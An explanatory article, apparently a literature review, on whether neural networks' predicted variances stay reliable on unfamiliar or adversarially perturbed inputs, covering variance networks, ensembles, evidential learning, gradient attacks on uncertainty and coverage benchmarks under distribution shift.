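# Can a neural network's own variance estimate be trusted on adversarial or unfamiliar inputs?

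## How a network predicts its own variance, and what it would mean to trust it

Regression means predicting a number from an input, such as the price of a house from its size and location, or the distance to each point in a scene from a photograph. A neural network for regression usually outputs only a prediction, but some networks also output a variance, which estimates how far the true value may lie from the prediction. Engineers can use this estimate to decide when a system may act on a prediction and when a person should check it first.

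The network computes this variance the same way it computes the prediction, through weights fitted to training data. The variance may therefore be wrong on inputs unlike that data, and someone who can tamper with the input may be able to change the variance along with the prediction.

### The loss that trains the variance

*Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) introduced the standard design. One output unit gives the predicted mean μ(x) for an input x, and another gives the predicted variance σ²(x), using an exponential function to keep it positive. We call this a variance network. Other names include mean-variance network and heteroscedastic network (statisticians call noise heteroscedastic when its size depends on the input).

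Training data contain a target for the mean but none for the variance: a list of house prices does not include how uncertain each price was. Nix and Weigend got round this by treating each observed value y as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with the predicted mean and variance, and training the network to make the observed values as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one example is

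L = ½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant.

The second term shrinks as the variance grows, so on an example with a large error a higher variance lowers the loss. The first term grows with the variance, which makes a high variance everywhere expensive. Suppose a prediction misses by 2, so that the squared error is 4. Leaving out the constant, the loss at three possible variances is:

| Predicted variance | First term | Second term | Loss |
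|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1.386 | 0.125 | 1.51 |

The loss is lowest when the variance is 4, the squared error. This holds in general, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is zero exactly where the variance equals the squared error. Over many similar inputs, the best variance is their average squared error. Nix and Weigend point out that the updates to the variance unit are equivalent to training a separate network with the squared errors as its targets. The loss also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, though only on the training examples. A variance four times too small adds 0.81 to the minimum loss, while one four times too large adds only 0.32.

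The predicted variance also affects how the network learns the mean. The loss divides each squared error by the variance, so examples with a high predicted variance count for less. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, call this learned loss attenuation and credit it with making training more robust to noisy data. Early in training, however, it can slow learning on inputs the network has not yet fitted, because their large errors raise the predicted variance and so reduce their weight in the loss. Nix and Weigend therefore trained the mean first, then the variance on the half of the data not used for the mean, then both together. They used separate halves because a network that overfits makes unusually small errors on its training points, and a variance learned from those errors would also be too small.

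That risk has grown with the size of networks, because a large modern network can fit every training point exactly, noise included. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, show from the gradient of the loss that the predicted variance then shrinks towards zero, and shrinks faster the smaller it gets. In their experiments, many existing training methods did well if they used a held-out dataset to rescale the variance afterwards. Without one, the variances shrank to almost nothing and the uncertainty estimates on test data were extremely poor. So even on familiar inputs, a variance network needs to be corrected with data that its mean has not fitted.

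### Which uncertainty the variance expresses

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a handwritten "5" that looks so much like an "S" that no amount of study settles which it is. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is someone who knows little about mushrooms and is unsure whether one is poisonous, which learning about mushrooms would help resolve. Statistics has an older, similar distinction. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* splits the gap between an observation and a prediction into the distance from the fitted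 curve to the true curve, plus the noise around the true curve. A confidence interval covers only the first part, and a prediction interval covers both.

Training a single variance network with the negative log-likelihood teaches it to predict aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal say this approach does not capture epistemic uncertainty, and they tested the difference on estimating depth from single photographs. They measured epistemic uncertainty by dropout sampling, which switches off random parts of the network over repeated passes and records how much the output changes. As the training set grew from a quarter of Make3D, a collection of laser-scanned scenes, to a half and then the whole, the average epistemic variance on Make3D test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then 2.78. The predicted variance barely changed, going from 0.506 to 0.521 and then 0.485. They then gave the fully trained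 network images from NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes that was not in its training data. The epistemic variance rose to 4.87, while the predicted variance fell slightly to 0.461. These runs used a close relative of the Gaussian loss, and Kendall and Gal did not report the depth error on the indoor scenes, so the result shows that the predicted variance stayed flat on unfamiliar images but not how wrong the predictions were.

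"Aleatoric" is still too narrow a label for what the network learns, because the loss includes the error whatever its cause. Nix and Weigend described their variance as the sum of the noise and the model's misfit, and Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, isolated the misfit. They trained networks of three sizes on the curve y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x, which has no noise. The smaller networks could not fit the whole curve. Within the training range, their predicted variance reliably showed where they went wrong, because a higher variance there reduced the loss. Neither dropout sampling nor disagreement among separately trained networks did so. The predicted variance can therefore reveal errors that some measures of epistemic uncertainty miss, provided the network made similar errors on the training data.

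### Ensembles, evidential networks and Dirichlet networks

The usual way to add the missing epistemic part is an ensemble: several networks trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, built one out of variance networks. They recommend five members, all trained on the full dataset but from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. If member m outputs mean μₘ and variance σₘ², the M members together give

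μ\* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*².

If two members predict means of 0 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the combined mean is 2 and the combined variance is (1 + 17)/2 − 4 = 5. The average predicted variance contributes 1 of that 5, and the spread between the means contributes 4. If both members had predicted a mean of 2, the combined variance would have been 1. The combined variance can therefore reflect epistemic uncertainty, but only if the members disagree where they are wrong, which they did not always do in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues.

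An ensemble of five costs about five times as much to train and run as one network. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, set out to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single pass. Their evidential network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which together describe a distribution over the possible means and variances of the target. The quantities of interest follow directly:

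- prediction: γ
- aleatoric uncertainty: β / (α − 1)
- epistemic uncertainty: β / (ν(α − 1))

The output ν acts as a count of imaginary observations that support the predicted mean. With α = 3 and β = 4, the aleatoric uncertainty is 2. The epistemic uncertainty is 1 if ν is 2, and 0.1 if ν is 20. During training, a penalty of |y − γ|(2ν + α) discourages large values of ν and α where the prediction is off. But ν is also an output of a learned function, and the penalty applies only to training examples, so this epistemic uncertainty is open to the same doubts on strange inputs as a predicted variance.

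Dirichlet networks do something similar for classification. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class. A Dirichlet network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Evidential classifiers are one type of Dirichlet network. With three classes, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class an average probability of one third. The first set spreads its weight evenly over every possible list, which suits an input the network has learned nothing relevant about. The second concentrates its weight around the list with three equal entries, which suits an ambiguous input. An ordinary classifier would output one third for each class in both cases. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, describe their version as an efficient way to emulate an ensemble.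 Much of the research on attacks against uncertainty estimates studies classifiers like these, and its results may not apply to a regression network that predicts a variance.

### Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the network was trained on, such as the indoor photographs in the depth experiment. Such inputs can occur without anyone intending harm. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network go wrong. The attack budget, written ε, limits the size of the change. In image research, it is often the most that any single pixel's value may change. The two problems overlap less than one might expect, because an adversarial example can look identical to a familiar image to a person.

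Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why tiny changes to the inputs can have large effects on the output. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of 0.01, and an attacker moves each input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output. Each move raises the output by about 0.0001, so together they raise it by 1. The total grows with the number of inputs, even if each input still moves by only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

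Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) turns this into an attack with one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss L, and the attack shifts all the values at once, each by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. On handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its confidence gave almost no warning of the errors.

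*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the most effective change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each one it recomputes the gradient and, if the input is outside the budget, moves it back within the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Resisting FGSM alone is therefore rather weak evidence that a defence works.

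Both recipes leave the choice of L open. A prediction attack uses a measure of how wrong the prediction is and ignores the uncertainty, while an uncertainty attack uses the reported uncertainty as L. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty attack. An overconfidence attack searches within the budget for the change that lowers the uncertainty most, and an underconfidence attack searches for the one that raises it most. For a variance network, a one-step overconfidence attack would be x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓσ²(x)). This formula does not include the true value y, so the attacker does not need to know it.

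An attacker could cause harm by changing only the uncertainty estimate. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a system that counts people in a crowd for the police. If bad weather makes it undercount, an artificially low uncertainty would lead officers to trust the count. In a hospital, an artificially high uncertainty on tumour scans would cause doctors to do many needless checks.

Regression allows an attack in between, in which L is the negative log-likelihood. This attack can push the variance up or down, depending on where it starts. If the variance is already smaller than the squared error, shrinking it further raises the loss, and if it is larger, enlarging it raises the loss. Two experiments described as using "an FGSM attack" on a variance network may therefore have pushed the variance in opposite directions.

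### What a trustworthy variance would do

One standard is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. For a Gaussian, the 90% interval extends about 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Nix and Weigend reported early figures for the interval of two standard deviations, which should cover 95.4% of true values. On artificial data that matched their assumptions, the network covered 94.6% of new points. On measurements of a laser's intensity, it covered 94.9% of the training points but only 88.0% of new ones. The new points came from the same laser, so coverage fell even without unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

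Ranking quality is a different standard that measures how well the uncertainty orders predictions from most to least accurate, regardless of its absolute scale. For example, if four predictions miss by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and have predicted standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the ranking is perfect. But the 90% intervals extend only 0.16, 0.33, 0.49 and 0.66 either side of the predictions, so none contains the true value and coverage is zero. Multiplying every standard deviation by ten would make all four intervals contain the true value without changing the ranking. Conversely, a network that gives every prediction an interval of the same width, wide enough to contain the true value 90% of the time, has correct coverage but no ability to rank.

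Whether ranking or coverage matters more depends on the use. A hospital that sends the least certain tenth of its scans to a second doctor needs only a good ranking, while an engineer who must guarantee a safety margin needs accurate coverage. If the ranking is good, rescaling the variance estimates on held-out data can often correct the coverage, at least while new inputs resemble the held-out ones.

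Even the true standard deviation can't rank errors perfectly, because each error is a random draw and a noisy input sometimes produces a small one. On Nix and Weigend's artificial data, the true standard deviation had a correlation of 0.58 with the size of the actual errors, and the predicted one came close at 0.55. A good ranking on familiar data also doesn't show that a network will cope with unfamiliar data. Kendall and Gal found that their aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties ranked pixels in much the same way on ordinary test images but behaved differently on the unfamiliar indoor scenes.

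Coverage and ranking quality are both averages over a test set, so they can look good even when the variance estimate fails on adversarial or unfamiliar inputs. With 90% coverage, 100 of 1,000 predictions miss, and 20 of those could be attacked inputs with huge errors and tiny variances. The same problem arises without an attacker when a system's own search selects the inputs on which its model looks best. A third standard is therefore that the variance should rise on the specific inputs where the prediction fails, and by enough to match the error. Suppose an attack increases the typical error from 1 to 10 and the predicted standard deviation from 1 to 2. The variance has quadrupled, but the typical error is now five predicted standard deviations instead of one. An experiment that reports only that uncertainty "increased under attack" doesn't show whether it increased enough.

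### Should an attacked input be flagged or handled correctly?

Suppose someone alters a photograph too slightly for any viewer to notice, and the network's depth estimate comes out wrong. One response is that the network should have reported high uncertainty, so that a person or a backup system could take over without anyone having to solve the harder problem of making the network right. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, treat detecting adversarial examples as one of three important tasks for the uncertainty of Dirichlet networks. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues describe an early success with dropout sampling on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where a threshold on the variance caught 96% of adversarial examples with 1% false alarms. They report that a later attack, which lowered the variance while changing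 the predicted class, got past the same defence 98% of the time, though it needed notably large changes to the images. If small changes can reliably trigger the flag, an attacker can also make the system refuse good inputs.

The other response is that the network should have got the depth right. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that if a change is smaller than the precision of the sensor, a rational classifier has no reason to treat the two images differently. On this view, the altered photograph is as clear as the original, and a sudden jump in uncertainty would be a mistake. Mądry and colleagues built on this idea with adversarial training against PGD, which minimises the worst loss the attack can find within the budget. If that loss were small for every allowed change, no attack within the budget could succeed, but this was hard to achieve. Their best networks correctly classified more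 than 89% of attacked digits but only 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. The errors that remain after such training can still be confident. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the ones it still got wrong was 81.4%.

The second response makes most sense for a familiar input with a small change, where the network can still find the right answer. For an out-of-distribution input, the training data may not support any answer, and a high variance is the best possible result. In both cases, the network should avoid making a wrong prediction with a small variance. In terms of the loss, the predicted variance on an attacked input should still be about as large as the squared error, which a network can achieve by keeping the error small or increasing the variance.

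## Theory: what the training loss leaves undetermined away from the data

The loss of a variance network is a sum over training examples, and each term depends only on the mean and variance the network outputs at that example's input. Two networks with the same outputs at every training input therefore have the same loss, even if one outputs a variance of 50 and the other 0.02 at some other input. Which one training produces depends on the architecture, which limits the shapes the variance can take beyond the data, and on the optimiser, including its random initial weights.

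### Following the variance out of the data

For one common design, simple algebra gives the variance far from the data. A ReLU network consists of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is linear except at the kink where z crosses zero, so the network as a whole divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear inside each one. Now start at a point x₀ and move away in a fixed direction d, so that the input is x₀ + t·d with t growing. This path crosses a finite number of boundaries, and after the last one it stays in a single region for good. From there on, the number that the network converts into a variance is

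s(t) = a + b·t

for some constants a and b. Designers usually make this number positive with an exponential, eˢ, or with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˢ), which is close to s when s is large and close to eˢ when s is very negative. If b is positive, the exponential variance grows exponentially and the softplus variance grows linearly. If b is negative, both shrink exponentially towards zero.

No training example lies this far out, so no term of the loss directly constrains the slope b. Part of the slope continues the variance's trend at the edge of the data. Another part can come from units whose kinks lie outside the data. In a network with one hidden layer, such a unit may output zero at every training input. The gradient for its weights is then also zero, so they keep their random initial values unless weight decay shrinks them.

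Consider a network with one input x that was trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and correctly predicts a variance of 1 throughout that range. Just beyond x = 1, a single unit switches on and gives s a slope of either +1 or −1. Suppose the true curve is flat, but the predicted mean drifts away from it by 0.5 for each unit of x beyond 1. The predicted mean is wrong by 2 at x = 5 and by 5 at x = 11.

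| Variance function | Slope of s | Variance at x = 5 | Error at x = 5, in predicted standard deviations | Variance at x = 11 | Error at x = 11, in predicted standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | +1 | 54.6 | 0.27 | 22,026 | 0.03 |
| Exponential | −1 | 0.018 | 14.8 | 0.000045 | 742 |
| Softplus | +1 | 4.55 | 0.94 | 10.5 | 1.54 |
| Softplus | −1 | 0.031 | 11.4 | 0.000078 | 566 |

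All four networks have the same training loss. With a negative slope, the predicted variance shrinks as the error grows. A positive slope is safer, but with softplus the error still outgrows the predicted standard deviation, because the error grows with the distance from the data and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that distance. At x = 101, the error is 50, or about five predicted standard deviations. With the exponential, the variance soon becomes too large to be useful. In a network of tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, the variance would settle at some constant.

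The same algebra gives a reason to expect more from ensembles. Far from the data, each member's mean is a straight line, and the lines usually have different slopes. The variance between members and the squared error then both grow with the square of the distance, so the error measured in standard deviations levels off, though possibly at too high a value. For example, if three members have slopes of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the true function is flat, the error approaches about six standard deviations.

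The variance can be undetermined even for inputs close to the training data. If one pixel is zero in every training image, the gradient for the weights attached to it is always zero, so those weights keep their random initial values. An image with only that pixel changed is close to the training images, yet no training example constrains how the variance responds to the change. Small adversarial changes can therefore make the variance estimate unreliable for the same reason that very unfamiliar inputs can.

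### Faults that arise during training

The loss does constrain the variance at the training inputs, but it can push the variance to a useless value. When a large network fits its training points exactly, the loss on each one is just ½ ln σ², which falls without limit as the variance shrinks towards zero. It is −2.3 at a variance of 0.01 and −4.6 at 0.0001. If the network outputs the log of the variance, the gradient on that log stays at ½ however small the variance gets, so the variance shrinks for as long as training continues. A new input between two training points will probably get a tiny variance too, but its error will not be zero, because the new observation has its own noise.

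A second fault is that the loss gives less weight to examples with a high predicted variance. Training pulls the predicted mean towards the observed value with a strength of (y − μ)/σ². Suppose the network misses one point by 3 and another by 0.1, and that both variances already equal the squared errors, 9 and 0.01. The pull is 3/9, or about 0.33, at the first point and 0.1/0.01, or 10, at the second, so the badly fitted point has a thirtieth of the influence of the well-fitted one. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic and credit Seitzer and colleagues with recognising it. The network assigns a high variance to poor predictions instead of improving them, and the points it already fits well continue to dominate training. A point may therefore have a high variance because training gave it little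 weight, even where the data have little noise.

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, called β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), a factor that the optimiser treats as a constant. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as plain squared error. Stirn and colleagues wanted a guarantee. They call a variance network faithful if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network trained without a variance output, and they achieve this with two changes:

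- They multiply the gradient for the mean by the predicted variance, which cancels the division and leaves the plain error.
- They stop the gradient for the variance from altering the layers that the mean and variance share.

With both changes, every weight that affects the mean receives the same update at each step as it would in a network trained only on squared error. If the two networks start from the same random weights, they therefore end up predicting identical means. This guarantee doesn't cover the variance, which is still fitted only to the training examples.

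The second change also has a drawback, which Jordahn and colleagues illustrate with data in which the mean depends only on one input, x₁, and the size of the noise only on another, x₂. Layers trained only to predict the mean can discard x₂ without losing accuracy, and the variance output then cannot recover it. They call this representation collapse. The discarded information may be what distinguishes an unfamiliar input from a familiar one, and if both produce the same features, they get the same variance.

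A smooth classifier must be unsure near the boundary between its classes, but in a variance network, a smooth mean does not limit the separate variance output. For example, if a two-class classifier's score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary the score is at most 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The classifier may still be very confident far from the boundary.

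Even features that retain the information needed to recognize an unfamiliar input may hold it in a form the variance output cannot use. A typical variance output applies softplus to one weighted sum of the last layer's features. If the variance rises in one direction of that feature space, it must fall in the opposite direction, so it cannot rise in every direction away from the training data.

### Fitting the variance after the mean

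Jordahn and colleagues propose one procedure to address all of these faults. They train a network to predict only the mean, freeze it, and fit the variance on held-out data, where the errors are realistic. To avoid depending on the last layer, they attach a separate linear variance output to each of several layers and average the variances. Unlike Nix and Weigend's three-stage training, the method never trains the mean and variance together.

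The main test used QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules, with ten chemical properties to predict. Three further tasks were to predict a person's age from a photograph, house prices in California, and the release year of songs. The competing methods included the ordinary loss, β-NLL and faithful regression, and the researchers rescaled all their variances on the same held-out data. The new method had the best (lowest) negative log-likelihood on ten of the 13 tasks. For a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero, it scored −3.46, against −2.98 for the best competitor. It also worked on two large chemistry networks, each trained on at least 100 million molecules, without retraining them. On one of them, it scored −1.36, against 0.29 for a constant variance.

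These experiments support only part of the diagnosis. Linear variance outputs did worse on the last layer than on the best intermediate layer, as the theory of lost features predicts. But a small nonlinear network on the last layer fully closed the gap on 10 of the 13 tasks, so that layer usually still contained the information in a form that a linear output could not use. The results looked like genuine feature collapse on only two tasks.

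The researchers did not see the neglect of badly fitted points either. Ordinary variance networks predicted the mean about as well as mean-only networks when training continued until the mean had converged. The researchers suspect that earlier reports of inaccurate means came from stopping training when the validation likelihood was best, which can happen before the mean has converged. Stirn and colleagues, however, found that existing methods could produce significantly less accurate means. The loss gives data points unequal influence on the mean, but whether this does lasting harm seems to depend on how people train the network.

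Held-out data of the same kind as the training data cannot constrain the variance on other kinds of input. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by comparing a new method with the ordinary loss on 10,000 molecules from another collection, Alchemy. They measured how often a random Alchemy molecule received a higher variance than a random QM9 molecule, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For internal energy at absolute zero, the new method scored 0.709 and the ordinary loss 0.914, even though the new method had the better likelihood on familiar molecules. The same reversal occurred for three related energy targets. For the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital, the new method scored higher, at 0.867 against 0.680. Each method scored higher on five of the ten properties, so a better fit to familiar data did not reliably help the variance distinguish unfamiliar molecules from familiar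 ones.

### Why the loss cannot single out the right epistemic uncertainty

The ordinary loss, negative log-likelihood, rewards correct estimates of noise. If the outcomes at an input follow a Gaussian distribution, the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted mean and variance are the true ones, which makes the loss strictly proper. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that there seems to be no loss that does the same for epistemic uncertainty.

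The setting covers evidential networks for regression and classification. The network outputs a distribution Q over the possible distributions of the outcome. A narrow Q represents confidence about which distribution is right, and a wide Q represents ignorance. The loss L(Q, y) compares Q with a single observed outcome y. To be strictly proper, the loss would have to be lower in expectation for Q than for any other output whenever Q accurately represents what the learner knows.

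A coin example shows why this fails. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, while another knows that it has either two heads or two tails and considers both equally likely. The first has no epistemic uncertainty about the coin and the second has a great deal, but both assign probability one half to heads on the next toss. For both people, the expected loss of any output is half its loss on heads plus half its loss on tails. The same output is therefore best for both, and the loss gives them no incentive to answer differently.

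The same argument holds in general. When Q is accurate, the outcome y follows p̄, the average of the distributions in Q. The expected loss of any output R is then the average of L(R, y) over y drawn from p̄, which depends on Q only through p̄. If a different state of knowledge Q′ has the same average, a strictly proper loss would have to give the output Q a lower expected loss than the output Q′ when Q is accurate, and a higher one when Q′ is accurate. This is impossible because each output has the same expected loss in both cases.

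The argument assumes that each term of the loss compares one output with one outcome, and that the network can express several states of knowledge with the same average. Dirichlet networks can do this. For example, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class an average probability of 1/3, but the second distribution is much narrower. A loss may still be proper in a weaker sense, in which the accurate answer ties with others for the lowest expected loss. For example, let p̄(y) be the average probability that a distribution Q gives to the observed class y. With two classes, every Q with the correct average minimizes the expected value of the loss (1 − p̄(y))², however wide or narrow Q is.

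Bengs and colleagues show that the loss Amini and colleagues designed for evidential regression fails even this weaker test. Its penalty on errors grows with ν, the count of imaginary observations. A network that had learned the true mean and noise exactly should output an infinite ν. But noisy outcomes would still differ from the mean, making the penalty infinite, so a finite ν would give a lower loss. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, which means the estimated uncertainty depends partly on a prior assumption.

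### The dispute over evidential networks

The evidential regression loss also has a more concrete problem. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that without the penalty, its best solution is not unique. The network's four outputs determine the predicted distribution of y only through γ, α and the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. Take α = 3 and compare two networks with the same prediction γ:

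| | ν | β | β(1 + ν)/ν | Aleatoric, β/(α − 1) | Epistemic, β/(ν(α − 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Network B | 19 | 3.8 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

A and B predict the same distribution over outcomes, with a total variance of 2, but A's epistemic uncertainty is ten times B's. Only the penalty differs between them, and it is lower for smaller ν. If training minimised the loss completely, the penalty would push ν towards zero and turn the whole variance into "epistemic" uncertainty, however many examples the network had seen.

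Many evidential classifiers instead use a loss that averages an ordinary loss over the distributions in Q. Jürgens and colleagues show that, without a penalty, the best Q puts all its weight on a single distribution and so expresses no epistemic uncertainty. The usual remedy is a penalty that pulls Q towards a uniform distribution. They describe its effect as an uncertainty budget, because the strength of the penalty sets the total epistemic uncertainty over the training points.

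They also compared evidential networks with a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty. To get this measure, they trained an ordinary two-class network on each of 100 fresh datasets and recorded how much the predictions varied across the datasets. All the training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the test inputs ran from 0 to 1. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from the direct measure, particularly above 0.5, where there was no training data. Changing the strength of the penalty did not noticeably help.

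Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a wide class of Dirichlet networks learns. On familiar inputs, the best parameter for each class is 1 + p/λ, where p is the true probability of the class and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and λ is 0.01, the parameters are 71, 21 and 11. If λ is 0.1, they are 8, 3 and 2, which means far more epistemic uncertainty. The formula does not include the number of training examples, and when Shen and colleagues trained such networks on larger and larger datasets, accuracy improved but epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. They also found errors in proofs from an earlier paper by Bengs and colleagues, although their own theorem supports a stronger version of that paper's main conclusion.

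These networks have nevertheless done well at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is because detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty, and the ranking can be right even when the values themselves are meaningless. Shen and colleagues also regard the methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs rather than measures of uncertainty. They instead train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. The result of Bengs and colleagues does not apply here, because the evidential network learns from a whole distribution instead of single outcomes. In their experiments, it detected unfamiliar images better than most of the other evidential methods, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training data grew, as it should, but training the extra networks took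 more computation. The evidential network still has to extrapolate on inputs unlike any used in training.

In defence of evidential learning, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) say in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* that high uncertainty far from the data is an intentional part of the design, promoted by the penalty towards a uniform distribution. But training computes this penalty only on training examples, and as Shen and colleagues note, a network that outputs its Dirichlet parameters directly can give them arbitrary values on unseen inputs. Pandey and colleagues identify a different flaw. When the network assigns no evidence to any class, the gradient vanishes and the network stops learning from that example. One such classifier reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They propose an extra loss term to keep the network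 learning from these examples.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the theory behind evidential classification by reinterpreting its uncertainty estimate. They show that the method follows from a generalised form of Bayesian updating, in which the network's outputs act as counts of imaginary observations. However, the method uses a single set of weights and so ignores uncertainty about them. They therefore call the remaining uncertainty "distributional", and accept the critics' point that it does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They thus give the method a coherent basis, but concede that it does not measure how much the model would improve with more data.

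*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) treats evidential learning as a useful approximation and uses it to estimate how relevant search results are from users' clicks. The paper accepts that the loss does not lead to the right epistemic distribution, and relies on a penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test for classifiers that output a distribution over probabilities. The test checks whether, among inputs given the same distribution, the average predicted probability matches how often the class occurs. Hoarau proves that if a classifier passes, the width of its distribution adds no information about the outcome beyond the average. As with the coin, single outcomes cannot confirm that the width is right.

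### From possible failure to actual failure

These results show which behaviours are possible under the losses, but not how often trained networks fail. The slope b could have either sign, but the two need not be equally common. If a network fits the edge of its data poorly because examples are scarce there, its predicted variance may already be rising at the edge, and linear extrapolation would then tend to continue the rise beyond the data.

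In the molecule experiment, the ordinary loss did not require a higher variance on Alchemy molecules, yet variance networks trained with it scored between 0.680 and 0.925 on the ten properties, always better than chance. The architecture may have helped, because these networks add up a positive variance for each atom and Alchemy includes larger molecules than QM9. But the faithful networks also added up their variances by atom, and they scored 0.399 on one property, no better than chance. These scores measure only whether the variance was higher on unfamiliar molecules, not whether it rose as much as the error. That depends on the network and the data, so it has to be measured.

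## Experiments on data that differ from the training set

Researchers check whether the predicted variance rises as much as the error by training networks on one kind of data, testing them on another, and counting how many true values fall inside the predicted intervals. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) did this for photographs and medical scans in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, and later studies of regression have reused their datasets.

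### Coverage on shifted images

The benchmark has eight datasets of small images, and the network predicts a single number from each image. Six datasets contain real images. The other two are synthetic. One has microscope images in which the network counts cells, and the other has renderings of chairs for which it estimates the viewing angle. Each synthetic dataset also has one version with no shift and another with a different shift, which brings the total to twelve.

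Every method used ResNet34, a common image network, and each dataset had between 6,592 and 20,614 training images. Gustafsson and colleagues compared five ways to produce a 90% interval:

- a variance network
- an ensemble of five variance networks
- an ensemble of five ordinary networks, whose disagreement sets the width
- quantile regression, in which a network outputs the two ends of the interval directly
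- conformal prediction, which gives every prediction an interval of the same width, based on an ordinary network's errors on held-out images

Before the test, the researchers widened or narrowed each method's intervals by a constant amount so that exactly 90% of the true values in a held-out set fell inside. The held-out images resembled the training images, so a large drop in coverage on the test images must come from the shift in the data. The table gives the percentage coverage on the test images for three of the methods.

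| Number to predict | Training images | Test images | Variance network | Ensemble of variance networks | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells (synthetic) | 1–200 cells | 1–200 cells | 90 | 90 | 91 |
| Cells-Tails | 51–150 cells | 1–200 cells | 54 | 59 | 55 |
| Cells-Gap | Below 50 or above 150 | 1–200 cells | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| Chair angle (synthetic) | 0–90° | 0–90° | 90 | 91 | 91 |
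| ChairAngle-Tails | 15–75° | 0–90° | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 0–30° or 60–90° | 0–90° | 69 | 73 | 66 |
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 84 | 87 | 87 |
| Volume of a heart chamber | After contraction (smaller) | Before contraction (larger) | 73 | 80 | 60 |
| Brain tumour area | Random selection of scans | Other scans from the same collection | 87 | 87 | 89 |
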